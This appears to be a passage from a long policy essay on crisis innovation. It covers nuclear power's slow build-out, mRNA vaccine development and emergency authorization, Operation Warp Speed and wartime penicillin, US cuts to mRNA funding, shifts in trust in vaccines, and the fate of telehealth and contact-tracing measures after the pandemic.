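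Critics reply that reactors arrive too late and cost too much. The 16 that opened from 2023 to 2025 took an average of 10.9 years to build, and none met its original schedule, LB.ua reports. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* calculates that the world added 180 times as much solar and wind capacity as nuclear capacity in 2025. Comparing capacity overstates the lead of renewables, because a reactor produces far more electricity per gigawatt over a year. But at typical capacity factors of 15 percent for solar, 30 percent for wind and 84 percent for nuclear, the Status Report's later figures of 510 GW of solar and 159 GW of wind still imply more than 30 times as much electricity from the new solar and wind as from the new reactors.

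The critics have the better case against relying on new reactors to cut emissions over the next decade in countries that no longer build them regularly. A dollar spent on another Vogtle would buy much less clean power than a dollar spent on solar panels, even with some batteries. The case for firm power is stronger for the 2040s, when grids may have little fossil fuel left. It is strongest for existing plants, where a cent or two per kilowatt-hour keeps clean power available now. Tripling nuclear capacity may be more than the climate requires. The IEA's path to net-zero emissions by 2050 includes 1,079 GW of nuclear capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA*.

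### A distant target and a buyer with a deadline

In the World Nuclear Association's *Growing Momentum Behind the Global Pledge to Triple Nuclear Energy by 2050*, the association's head, Sama Bilbao y León, calls each signature on the pledge a "demand signal". But a signature gives a builder no price, quantity or delivery date, and a bank cannot lend against it. In *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin, a critic of nuclear power, credits the pledge with only one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell C in England. He omits Ontario's 2025 decision to build a small reactor at Darlington, though the pledge may not have led to either decision.

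A government can make no progress this year without breaking a promise for 2050, and most of the leaders who signed will be out of office by then. The whole world also shares the benefit of lower emissions, while local customers pay for the reactor. In California, by contrast, the governor could expect voters to blame him for a blackout the following summer.

A company that needs electricity by a certain date has a similar reason to act, because it loses money if the power is late. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, now attributes the growth he expects to electrification, AI data centers and technology firms' demand for reliable carbon-free power, according to the Associated Press' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026).

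## COVID-19, mRNA vaccines and emergency authorization

In 2020 governments themselves were the buyers, and they needed a vaccine quickly. COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, so a vaccine that came a month late would save far fewer lives. On December 11, eleven months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, the FDA authorized a vaccine made from messenger RNA (mRNA). Britain had authorized the same vaccine nine days earlier. No regulator had authorized an mRNA vaccine before that, and nobody had shown in a large trial that one could prevent a disease until that autumn.

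### How an mRNA vaccine works

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene from its DNA into mRNA, then following the mRNA's instructions to build the protein. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one viral protein but no virus. For COVID-19, that protein is the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. The vaccinated person's cells make the spike for a short time, until the mRNA breaks down, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

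Manufacturers make most older vaccines by growing viruses or proteins in large cultures of living cells. This limits how fast they can respond to an outbreak, according to the Nobel Assembly (2023), which awarded that year's medicine prize for work on mRNA. Enzymes can make mRNA from a DNA template without living cells, so a factory that has the target's genetic sequence can switch to a new vaccine by changing the template.

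### Four obstacles

The idea of mRNA vaccines was decades old by 2020. *Developing mRNA for therapy* (Karikó, 2025) dates the discovery of mRNA to 1961, a method for making it outside cells to 1984, and its testing as a vaccine in animals to the early 1990s. The Hungarian biochemist Katalin Karikó and the American immunologist Drew Weissman shared the Nobel Prize for overcoming the first obstacle, an unwanted immune reaction.

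Many viruses carry RNA, so human cells have sensors that detect foreign RNA and trigger an immune response. Synthetic mRNA set off these sensors, causing inflammation, and the cells made little of the intended protein. According to *The forerunners and successful partnerships behind the BioNTech mRNA vaccine*, Karikó failed to win grants for her work and moved from lab to lab in search of funding until she met Weissman at a copy machine in 1997.

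Karikó and Weissman noticed that mRNA from mammalian cells did not cause the inflammation that synthetic mRNA did. Mammalian cells chemically modify some of the four bases, or "letters", in their RNA, but the synthetic mRNA was unmodified. The two researchers made several variants with modified bases and gave each to dendritic cells, which help start immune responses. The inflammation almost disappeared. They published this result in 2005, and in 2008 and 2010 they showed that modified mRNA also produced much more protein. Other researchers later found a modification that worked even better, according to *Messenger RNA vaccines and beyond*, and both successful mRNA COVID vaccines used it.

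*The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that some researchers argued unmodified mRNA would be the better approach. The German company CureVac used it in a COVID vaccine, and its 2021 trial found an efficacy of only 48 percent, with 83 cases among vaccinated people and 145 among those given a placebo. This result supports Karikó and Weissman's case for modified mRNA, but the vaccines aren't directly comparable because CureVac used a smaller dose than its rivals and tested its vaccine against newer variants of the virus.

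The second obstacle was that enzymes in the body quickly destroy mRNA, and the third was that its negative charge makes it hard for it to cross a cell's outer membrane. In the 1980s the American biochemist Philip Felgner developed tiny, positively charged fatty bubbles that bound to genetic material, as UCI News' *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) describes. But permanently charged fats can be toxic, so chemists later designed fats that are neutral in the blood and become positive in acid. Manufacturers mix these fats with mRNA in acid, where the two stick together as a lipid nanoparticle. The cell then takes the particle into an acidic compartment, where the fats become charged again and help the mRNA escape.

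The FDA had already approved a drug with this delivery system in 2018. Patisiran, which treats a rare nerve disease, uses lipid nanoparticles to carry a different kind of RNA. The particles did not solve the storage problem, and Pfizer at first had to ship its vaccine at about −70°C.

The vaccine makers also needed the spike protein in the right shape. It changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies against the later shape may not stop infection. Researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with a stiffer one, proline, held it in its earlier shape. Moderna and BioNTech made the same two changes to the new virus's spike.

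The fourth obstacle was that nobody would pay for large trials. A final-stage vaccine trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the vaccine may have no customers if the outbreak ends first. SARS disappeared in 2004, and Zika cases fell sharply in 2017. A trial also can't measure efficacy once an outbreak ends, because too few participants fall ill.

### How stalled was it?

It is reasonable to call the field stalled in the 1990s, when Karikó could not get funding, but much less so by 2015. The drug companies Novartis and Shire had set up mRNA units in 2008, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA decided in 2012 to fund industry work on RNA vaccines. Moderna had raised more than $1 billion by 2015, according to a *Nature* history reposted in Subrealism's *The Tangled History Of Mr.NA Neo-Vaccinoidal Therapeutics* (2021). CureVac began testing a rabies vaccine in people in 2013,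 and Moderna soon followed with influenza vaccines.

Before COVID-19, research on mRNA vaccines was advancing, but nobody outside a trial had received one, and that might have stayed true for years. *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science* (Casadevall, 2021) credits the vaccines' success to that earlier research. The pandemic therefore sped up a technology that was nearly ready, which makes it weak evidence that an emergency could revive one with unsolved scientific problems.

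### From sequence to authorization in 336 days

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 10 | Chinese researchers' sequence of the virus becomes public |
| January 13 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle on a vaccine design |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| April 23 | First volunteers receive a vaccine from BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner |
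| July 27 | Both vaccines enter their large final trials |
| November 9 and 16 | Pfizer, then Moderna, announces its first efficacy results |
| November 20 | Pfizer applies to the FDA |
| December 2 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine and gives the first dose outside a trial six days later |
| December 11 | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer vaccine |
| December 18 | The FDA authorizes the Moderna vaccine |

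The first human trial began 69 days after scientists identified the virus, compared with 25 months for SARS, according to figures cited in *Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2020).

Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally take in sequence. Moderna started its first human trial before anyone had shown that the vaccine protected animals. Pfizer combined all the trial phases in one protocol, so it could move from one phase to the next without starting a new trial. Both companies manufactured doses while the trials were running, and the FDA reviewed data as they came in.

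Other steps were shorter. Design took days because the stabilized spike and the delivery system already existed. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials collected enough cases in under four months. The FDA decided on Pfizer's application in three weeks instead of the usual six to ten months. It also accepted about two months of follow-up, when it usually requires six or more.

The companies still ran large randomized trials with a placebo group. The FDA still checked manufacturing and asked its outside advisers to discuss each vaccine in public before deciding whether to authorize it.

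### Parallel bets, from penicillin to Warp Speed

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared the American response with the country's research program in the Second World War. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) worked with the military to choose problems and paid universities and companies to solve them. Its medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research, helped turn penicillin into a usable drug.

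Penicillin had nearly stalled by 1940. Alexander Fleming had described its effect on bacteria in 1929, in a paper few people noticed. Howard Florey's team at Oxford later tried it on a patient, but had so little that they recovered the drug from his urine to inject it again. The patient died when the supply ran out, as National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* recounts.

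To make more penicillin, American officials backed both growing the mold on a large scale and synthesizing the drug chemically, which the committee at first considered more promising. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) reports that the government contacted 175 potential producers of natural penicillin and eventually worked with 20. Chemists failed to find a practical synthesis during the war, but the producers had made 2.3 million doses in time for the D-Day landings, and by 1945 there was enough for civilians too. If the committee had backed only chemical synthesis, wounded soldiers would have had almost no penicillin.

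Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that this sort of duplication, wasteful in normal times, makes sense in a crisis because spending too much on research costs far less than spending too little. The arithmetic is the same as for a phage cocktail. If each vaccine candidate has, for illustration, an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n candidates works is

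1 − 0.7ⁿ,

or 30 percent for one candidate and 88 percent for six. The real gain is smaller if the candidates share a weakness, which is a good reason to choose different types of vaccine.

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program announced in spring 2020, supported eight vaccines, six of them publicly named, using mRNA and other methods. It paid for trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Most of its money went through a small federal agency called BARDA, whose COVID contracts had reached $26.5 billion by April 2021, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. These figures come from *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021).

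They also cite an estimate that COVID would cost the United States $16 trillion in health and economic losses through 2021, or about $22 billion a day over two years. Even if vaccines could prevent only a tenth of the daily loss, getting them nine days sooner would have repaid the roughly $20 billion in vaccine contracts. The estimate depends on how one values lives, and vaccines could not have prevented losses that had already happened. But the spending would look excessive only if the estimate were far too high.

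An advance purchase addresses the missing market. The government agrees to buy doses at a set price if the vaccine succeeds, so the company will have a customer even if the outbreak fades. In July 2020 the United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Pfizer took no US government money for development, though BioNTech received German government funding. Moderna received both development money and orders. In terms of the decision rule, governments took over much of C and ensured that companies would share in B.

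Gross and Sampat are less impressed by the rest of the American effort. Nobody coordinated research on treatments as the wartime committee had, so researchers ran many overlapping trials of the same drugs and competed for patients. No comparable program addressed important questions about masks, schools and lockdowns. Gross and Sampat also caution that Warp Speed's secrecy made it hard to judge how its leaders chose among candidates.

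Gross and Sampat's theory rests mostly on programs that worked, and they ask whether failed ones exist. The American synthetic fuel program of the early 1980s is a plausible example of a failure, since the need for it disappeared before most of its plants could be built. Pursuing several methods at once helps when nobody knows which will work, but it can't do much about a product that arrives too late.

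### What wartime research left behind

To measure lasting effects, Gross and Sampat collected the wartime committee's 590 research contracts and sorted them by medical subject. They compared publications from 1930 to 1970 in subjects the committee had supported and in subjects it had not.

The effect was largest in subjects that researchers had barely studied before the war. Publications in these subjects rose by nearly 100 percent relative to the comparison group by the early 1950s, and the gap was still about 60 percent in 1970, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025). Established subjects gained about 40 percent at their peak in 1946 but later lost most of it. Drug categories the committee had supported also produced one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories. Pfizer, a chemical company that joined the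 penicillin effort because it knew fermentation, went from 3.4 patents a year before 1945 to 42.8 in the 1950s.

The whole medical program cost about $400 million in today's money. Gross and Sampat attribute its lasting effects to the tools, skills and working relationships it created, which people could keep using in peacetime. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) finds a similar pattern for OSRD as a whole, with clusters of high-tech industry that lasted until at least the 1970s.

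But the committee did not choose its subjects at random, so it may have picked some that were about to grow anyway. The new subjects had grown little before the war, which makes this less likely, but penicillin would surely have attracted researchers eventually. Some gains also disappeared. Research on malaria drugs jumped during the war and then fell back, perhaps because the United States no longer had many troops in the tropics.

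### The two pivotal trials

The main objection to mRNA vaccines in early 2020 was that nobody knew whether they prevented disease in people. Two trials showed that they did. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas et al., 2020) reported Pfizer's results, and *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly et al., 2020) reported Moderna's. In both trials, volunteers received two injections of either vaccine or salt water, without knowing which.

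| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Minimum age | 16 | 18 |
| Time between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| COVID cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| COVID cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95 percent interval) | 95.0 percent (90.3–97.6) | 94.1 percent (89.3–96.8) |
| Severe cases, vaccine and placebo | 1 and 9 | 0 and 30 |
| Typical follow-up after second dose | About 2 months | About 2 months |

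Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine reduces the rate of disease. In Pfizer's main analysis, the vaccine group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years of observation, or 3.6 per 1,000 person-years. The placebo group had 162 in 2,222, or 72.9 per 1,000. The efficacy was therefore

1 − 3.6 / 72.9 ≈ 0.95.

About 0.04 percent of vaccinated people, not 5 percent, caught COVID during the trial, compared with 0.9 percent of those on placebo. In those first two months, the vaccine prevented about one case for every 119 people vaccinated, and it would prevent more the longer the protection and the epidemic lasted.

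Chance cannot plausibly explain a split of 8 to 162. The vaccine trials left almost no doubt about a benefit, whereas the diSArm phage trial, with 42 patients, could only suggest one. Pfizer's trial gave much weaker evidence about severe disease, because only ten severe cases occurred.

The trials counted people who had symptoms and a positive test, so they could not show how well the vaccines prevented symptomless infections or kept people from passing on the virus. They excluded pregnant women and, at first, children. Nobody knew how long protection would last. Most volunteers had sore arms, tiredness or headaches, but serious medical problems were about equally common in the vaccine and placebo groups.

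### Emergency use authorization

The FDA first authorized both vaccines for emergency use. The Nobel Assembly's announcement describes them as "approved" by December 2020, but the FDA did not fully approve Pfizer's vaccine until August 2021 and Moderna's until January 2022.

Congress created the emergency authorization power after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the Project BioShield Act of 2004 gave it its modern form. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies using it. The FDA may then authorize an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. For full approval, a manufacturer must show that its vaccine is safe and effective, normally with longer follow-up and a more complete inspection of the factories.

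"May be effective" is a low standard for a vaccine that millions of healthy people will take, so the FDA added conditions. In June 2020 it asked for an efficacy of at least 50 percent, with a lower confidence bound above 30 percent. In October it said that half the volunteers should have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, because most vaccine side effects appear within six weeks. The follow-up requirement delayed authorization until after the November election, as President Trump had complained it would.

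The FDA's authorization of hydroxychloroquine shows what could happen without such conditions. On March 28, 2020, the agency authorized this malaria drug for some hospital patients with COVID, based on laboratory experiments and small, poorly controlled reports. Trump had promoted it publicly. Britain's RECOVERY trial then randomly assigned patients to the drug or to ordinary care. Within 28 days, 27.0 percent of patients on hydroxychloroquine had died (421 of 1,561), compared with 25.0 percent of those on ordinary care (790 of 3,155). The difference could be due to chance, but the drug clearly was not saving many lives. The FDA withdrew the authorization on June 15.

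The same law allowed both decisions. The FDA required a large controlled trial before authorizing the vaccines, but it let doctors use hydroxychloroquine while others tested whether it worked, much as doctors have used phages for years under compassionate use.

### Answered, outweighed and still open

Emergency spending paid for the efficacy trials that mRNA vaccines had lacked, and the results fully answered the efficacy objection. That answer would have held even if COVID had vanished in January 2021. Regulators authorized the vaccines without the longer follow-up and other evidence needed for full approval, and the companies supplied much of that within about a year.

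Even very large trials can miss rare harms. The vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men and usually within days of the second dose. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, found a rate of about 106 per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17. Very few of the roughly 21,700 people vaccinated in Pfizer's trial were boys of that age, and even if all of them had been, one would expect only two or three cases. In December 2020, regulators could judge that the vaccine's benefit outweighed any harm too rare to show up in the trial, at least for older adults. They could not yet make that judgment carefully for teenage boys, who were at much less risk from COVID.

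The trials partly showed how long protection lasted. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (Thomas, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reported that efficacy fell from 96 percent in the first two months after the second dose to 84 percent after four to six months. But once the vaccine was authorized, leaving volunteers on placebo unprotected would have been hard to justify, so the companies offered them the vaccine, which gradually removed the comparison group. Researchers then had to compare people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not, and these groups differ in many other ways. New variants made it even harder to determine how long protection lasted, because protection against the original virus did not guarantee protection against later variants.

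Clinical trials could not settle whether people should be required to take the vaccine. Under the emergency law, the FDA must ensure that people know they may refuse an authorized product. The Justice Department concluded in July 2021 that this was only a duty to inform, so employers and schools could still require vaccination. The Pentagon waited for full approval and announced its mandate the next day. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular testing, but allowed a mandate for workers at health facilities that receive federal funds. Both rulings depended on how much power Congress had given the agencies. They did not resolve the dispute over consent, which later contributed to a wider loss of trust in vaccines.

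## What happened to mRNA vaccines and other pandemic measures after the emergency

By the time the US government ended its public health emergency in May 2023, most people had some immunity from vaccination, infection or both. American COVID deaths fell from more than 400,000 in 2021 to under 50,000 in 2024. Pfizer's sales of its COVID vaccine dropped from $37.8 billion in 2022 to $5.4 billion in 2024, and Moderna's from $18.4 billion to $3.1 billion.

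The number of doses fell even faster than sales revenue because the price rose. The US government paid Pfizer about $30 a dose for its last supplies, but the list price was about $120 once pharmacies and insurers became the buyers. About 81 percent of Americans had taken at least one dose by 2023, but only about 23 percent of adults took the updated vaccine in the winter of 2024–25. Much of this decline would have happened under any government, since the disease had become less dangerous.

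### The American government turns against mRNA

In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked a nearly $600 million contract for a Moderna bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5, HHS announced that BARDA, the agency that had handled most of Warp Speed's money, would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. BARDA would let a few late-stage contracts finish but start no new mRNA projects. That left mRNA vaccines with less BARDA support than before the pandemic, since the agency had funded a Moderna Zika vaccine in 2016.

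Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, claimed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to safer vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. He was partly right, because protection against COVID infection fades within months. But protection against severe illness lasts longer, and manufacturers have to update conventional flu vaccines for new strains too.

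Rosen's *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that scientists called the department's claims about safety and efficacy factually incorrect. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher, warned in AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) that the cuts could leave the country vulnerable in future pandemics. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in President Trump's first term, predicted that the cuts would lead to deaths, according to BioPharm International (2025). Trump had once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle". The cuts followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025).

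The FDA also ended the emergency authorizations for COVID vaccines in 2025 and narrowed its approvals (Manatt, *FDA Narrows COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals and Ends EUAs*, 2025). Its approvals for 2026–27 cover people aged 65 and older, as well as younger people at higher risk (Szabo, *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*, 2026). The FDA set similar limits for Nuvaxovid, which contains no mRNA, so the restriction concerns COVID vaccination more than mRNA technology.

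Official recommendations changed repeatedly. In June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members of ACIP, the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. That September the new members he appointed voted that people should get a COVID vaccine only after consulting a health care provider. They skipped the committee's normal review of evidence, according to FactCheck.org's *Q&A on the 2025-2026 COVID-19 Vaccines* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every committee vote after June 11, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026).

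The CDC's *Interim Clinical Considerations for Use of COVID-19 Vaccines in the United States* has since returned to the agency's July 2025 schedule, which recommends the vaccine for all adults. The CDC's recommendation therefore covers a healthy 40-year-old, although the FDA's approval does not. The government has appealed the judge's order, and the appeals judges questioned parts of it at a hearing in October, according to Muyskens's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* (2026). By March 2026, 30 states had already stopped using the CDC as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines without waiting for the courts, according to KFF's *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026).

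Some state legislators wanted to ban mRNA vaccines. Montana's House rejected a ban on their use in people by 66 votes to 34 in February 2025. An Iowa bill would have made giving one a misdemeanor, and an Idaho bill proposed a ten-year moratorium. None of the three bills became law that year, but Idaho did bar most businesses and schools from requiring medical treatments, including vaccines.

### An approved flu vaccine that is hard to get

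Influenza was an obvious next use for mRNA because the virus changes so often. But in 2023 Moderna's first mRNA flu vaccine produced a weaker antibody response to influenza B than an existing vaccine did, and the company had to revise it. In a later trial of about 40,800 adults aged 50 and older, those who received the revised vaccine had 26.6 percent fewer cases of flu than those who received a standard-dose shot (95 percent interval 16.7 to 35.4), according to Moderna (2026). If the standard shot prevented 40 percent of cases, for example, the new one would prevent 56 percent.

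In February 2026 the FDA refused to review the application, objecting that Moderna should have compared its vaccine with the stronger shots that doctors recommend for older people. The objection was scientifically reasonable, but Moderna's president told NPR that the agency had earlier agreed to a review (*FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot*, 2026). The FDA reversed itself in little more than a week, after an outcry and a promise from Moderna to do another study.

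The FDA approved the vaccine on August 5, as Park (2026), in *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine*, reports, exactly a year after HHS announced its cuts. For people aged 65 and older, the approval may depend on that further study, according to the legal newsletter thevaccinecourt (2026), in *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?*

A government can hold back a technology without banning it, for example by leaving a committee unable to meet. ACIP has not met in 2026, so it has not recommended the new vaccine, and private insurers do not have to cover it. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian, describes a 63-year-old man with asthma whose doctor advised him to get it. He found one pharmacy in his area that had it and paid $40. If ACIP makes no recommendation by the end of 2026, insurers can wait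 until January 2029 to cover the vaccine. The CDC has also stopped its flu vaccine campaigns, according to Scripps News' *The CDC stays quiet on flu* (2026).

### Other countries and other diseases

The European Commission authorized Moderna's combined flu and COVID vaccine in April 2026. Canada authorized that vaccine and Moderna's flu vaccine in November, though too late for this winter, according to HeadTopics' *Health Canada Approves Moderna mRNA Flu and Combo Vaccines* (2026). Moderna has also built factories in Britain, Canada and Australia under long-term agreements with their governments. In December 2025, CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, promised up to $54 million for the bird flu vaccine, less than a tenth of the value of the contract HHS had canceled.

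The most important new results are in cancer. To make a treatment called intismeran, Merck and Moderna identify mutations in a patient's tumor and produce mRNA that trains the immune system to attack cells carrying them. Patients also take Keytruda, a Merck drug that stops cancer cells from evading the immune system. The companies tested the combination in a trial of 1,137 people after surgeons had completely removed their melanoma. Two-thirds received both treatments, and the rest received only Keytruda.

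After two years, 82.2 percent of patients on the combination were alive and free of recurrence, compared with 70.0 percent of those on Keytruda alone, so the new treatment prevented a recurrence or death in that time for about one patient in eight. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the overall risk of recurrence or death was 42 percent lower. BioSpace's *ASCO* (2026) describes a close result, a 49 percent reduction, in an earlier trial with only 157 patients. The large trial has not yet shown that patients live longer. Moderna expects to start selling the treatment in 2027.

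Merck and Moderna's melanoma vaccine may not work as well for other cancers. In August BioNTech stopped a trial of its own personalized mRNA treatment for colorectal cancer because it was unlikely to succeed, according to BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026). Moderna's shares fell 17 percent on the day the detailed melanoma results came out. One analyst quoted in KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* had expected melanoma to be the best case.

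mRNA technology can probably outlast the need for COVID vaccines because it has another use, cancer treatment, which companies were pursuing before the pandemic. BioNTech's founders set out to treat cancer in 2008, and Merck and Moderna began working together on it in 2016. COVID vaccines then helped pay for that research. Moderna had about $18 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2022 and about $8 billion at the end of 2025, when its annual revenue was down to $1.9 billion. Smaller companies had no such reserve. Jeff Coller, an mRNA researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the cuts and the FDA's behavior had scared off their investors.

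Cancer treatment also avoids most of the political dispute, because it needs no ACIP recommendation and nobody proposes to require it. But it sustains only the parts of the technology that it shares with vaccines. Chemists continue to improve the mRNA and the lipid nanoparticles, while manufacturers learn to make a separate small batch for each patient. This prepares them poorly to produce hundreds of millions of identical doses. To keep the capacity for mass production, somebody has to buy seasonal vaccines or pay for idle production lines.

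### Trust in vaccines before and after

The clearest evidence on trust comes from polls in which Americans answered the same question before and after the pandemic. The table also includes vaccination records for children starting school.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccination is "extremely important" (Gallup) | 58 percent (2019) | 40 percent (2024) |
| The same, Republicans and leaners | 52 percent | 26 percent |
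| The same, Democrats and leaners | 67 percent | 63 percent |
| Benefits of the measles vaccine outweigh its risks (Pew) | 88 percent (2019) | 88 percent (2023) |
| Schools should require the measles vaccine (Pew) | 82 percent (2019) | 70 percent (2023) |
| The same, Republicans and leaners | 79 percent | 57 percent |
| Kindergartners vaccinated against measles (CDC) | 95.2 percent (2019–20) | 92.5 percent (2024–25) |

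At least until 2023, Americans turned against vaccine requirements much more than against the measles vaccine itself. Each poll sampled different people, so the results cannot show who changed their minds. Some of the shift among Republicans may have come from skeptics joining the party.

Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed over 440,000 people and found a steeper fall in trust. The share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. But the surveys began in the first weeks of the pandemic, when trust may have been unusually high.

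Partisanship explains much of the American pattern. In December 2020, before any government required the vaccine, 86 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans told the health research group KFF that they would probably or definitely take it. Mandates therefore cannot have created the gap, though they may have widened it. But UNICEF found in 2023 that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines had fallen in 52 of 55 countries, which American party politics cannot explain.

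The evidence on mandates is mixed. Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (*COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake*, 2022) found that weekly first doses rose by more than 60 percent after Canadian provinces announced that people would need proof of vaccination for places such as restaurants. Rains and Richards (2024) compared American states that required vaccination with states that banned such requirements. They found that mandates made little difference to the initial vaccination rate, and that states with mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu shots than expected. The two groups of states differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best. Still, a mandate could plausibly increase vaccinations at first but reduce them in later years.

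Known side effects are rare. For the 2023–24 vaccines, the FDA put the rate of myocarditis and pericarditis, a related inflammation, at about 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24, and 8 per million in everyone under 65. The rate among teenage boys after second doses in 2021 was several times higher. Even so, very few people would have known anyone affected, and myocarditis from mRNA vaccines is no reason to doubt the measles vaccine. The suspicion that officials were playing down the risk may have damaged trust in vaccines more than the cases themselves did.

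True posts can also mislead people about vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on how posts change people's intentions to get vaccinated with data on how many users saw them. They estimated that skeptical posts without a fact-checker's flag did 46 times as much harm as posts flagged as false, mainly because so few people saw the flagged ones. One widely viewed post was a newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. The death was real, but the headline encouraged readers to assume that the vaccine had caused it, which nobody had established.

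The misreading of vaccine injury reports could become a bigger problem. In October 2026 HHS proposed paying doctors to report possible vaccine injuries to a national database, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. The database accepts reports without proof that the vaccine was responsible. Payment may uncover injuries that doctors now miss, but it will also increase the number of true reports that people can misread as proof that a vaccine caused harm.

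### Telehealth and contact-tracing apps

Before the pandemic, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, paid for video appointments mainly when rural patients traveled to a clinic for them. In March 2020 the government let patients everywhere have these appointments from home. Telehealth visits under Medicare rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. Nearly half of eligible patients used telehealth in the spring of 2020, and about one in eight still did in late 2023.

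Congress made remote visits from home permanent only for mental health care. By February 2026 it had extended the other rules six times, most recently until the end of 2027. They lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown of 2025. The old worries about fraud and unnecessary appointments remain, and a short extension costs less in the federal budget than a permanent change. But patients and doctors have got used to remote visits, so few members of Congress want to be responsible for ending them.

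Almost nothing from contact-tracing apps outlasted the emergency. In Apple and Google's system, nearby phones exchanged random codes by Bluetooth. If a user tested positive, the app published that phone's codes, and other phones checked whether they had received any of them. No central database recorded who had met whom. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) estimated that the app for England and Wales prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Australia's app, which used a different system, cost about A$21 million and found only 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed.

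Britain closed its contact-tracing app in April 2023, and Germany suspended its own that June. Singapore's system came closer to giving the government a lasting new power. The government had promised to use the data only for tracing, but in January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to serious crimes, and the government later shut the system down.

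### Higgs's ratchet and the backlash account

The American economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows during wars and depressions and never shrinks all the way back. Officials and beneficiaries defend the new programs, and the public comes to accept powers it would once have resisted. For example, the United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the war and still withholds it today.

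According to the backlash account, when authorities override an objection in an emergency, the people who held it feel cheated, organize, and come back stronger. This account predicts that a measure will end up below its pre-crisis level, whereas the ratchet account predicts that it will end up above it. If the measure simply ends, it returns to its pre-crisis level.

| Measure | Before | After | Fits |
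|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare video visits from home | Rarely covered | Covered until the end of 2027 | Ratchet |
| Contact-tracing apps | None | None in regular use | Neither |
| Authorized mRNA vaccines | None | Several, for COVID, influenza and another respiratory virus | Ratchet, though evidence explains it better |
| BARDA's support for new mRNA vaccines | Some | None | Backlash |
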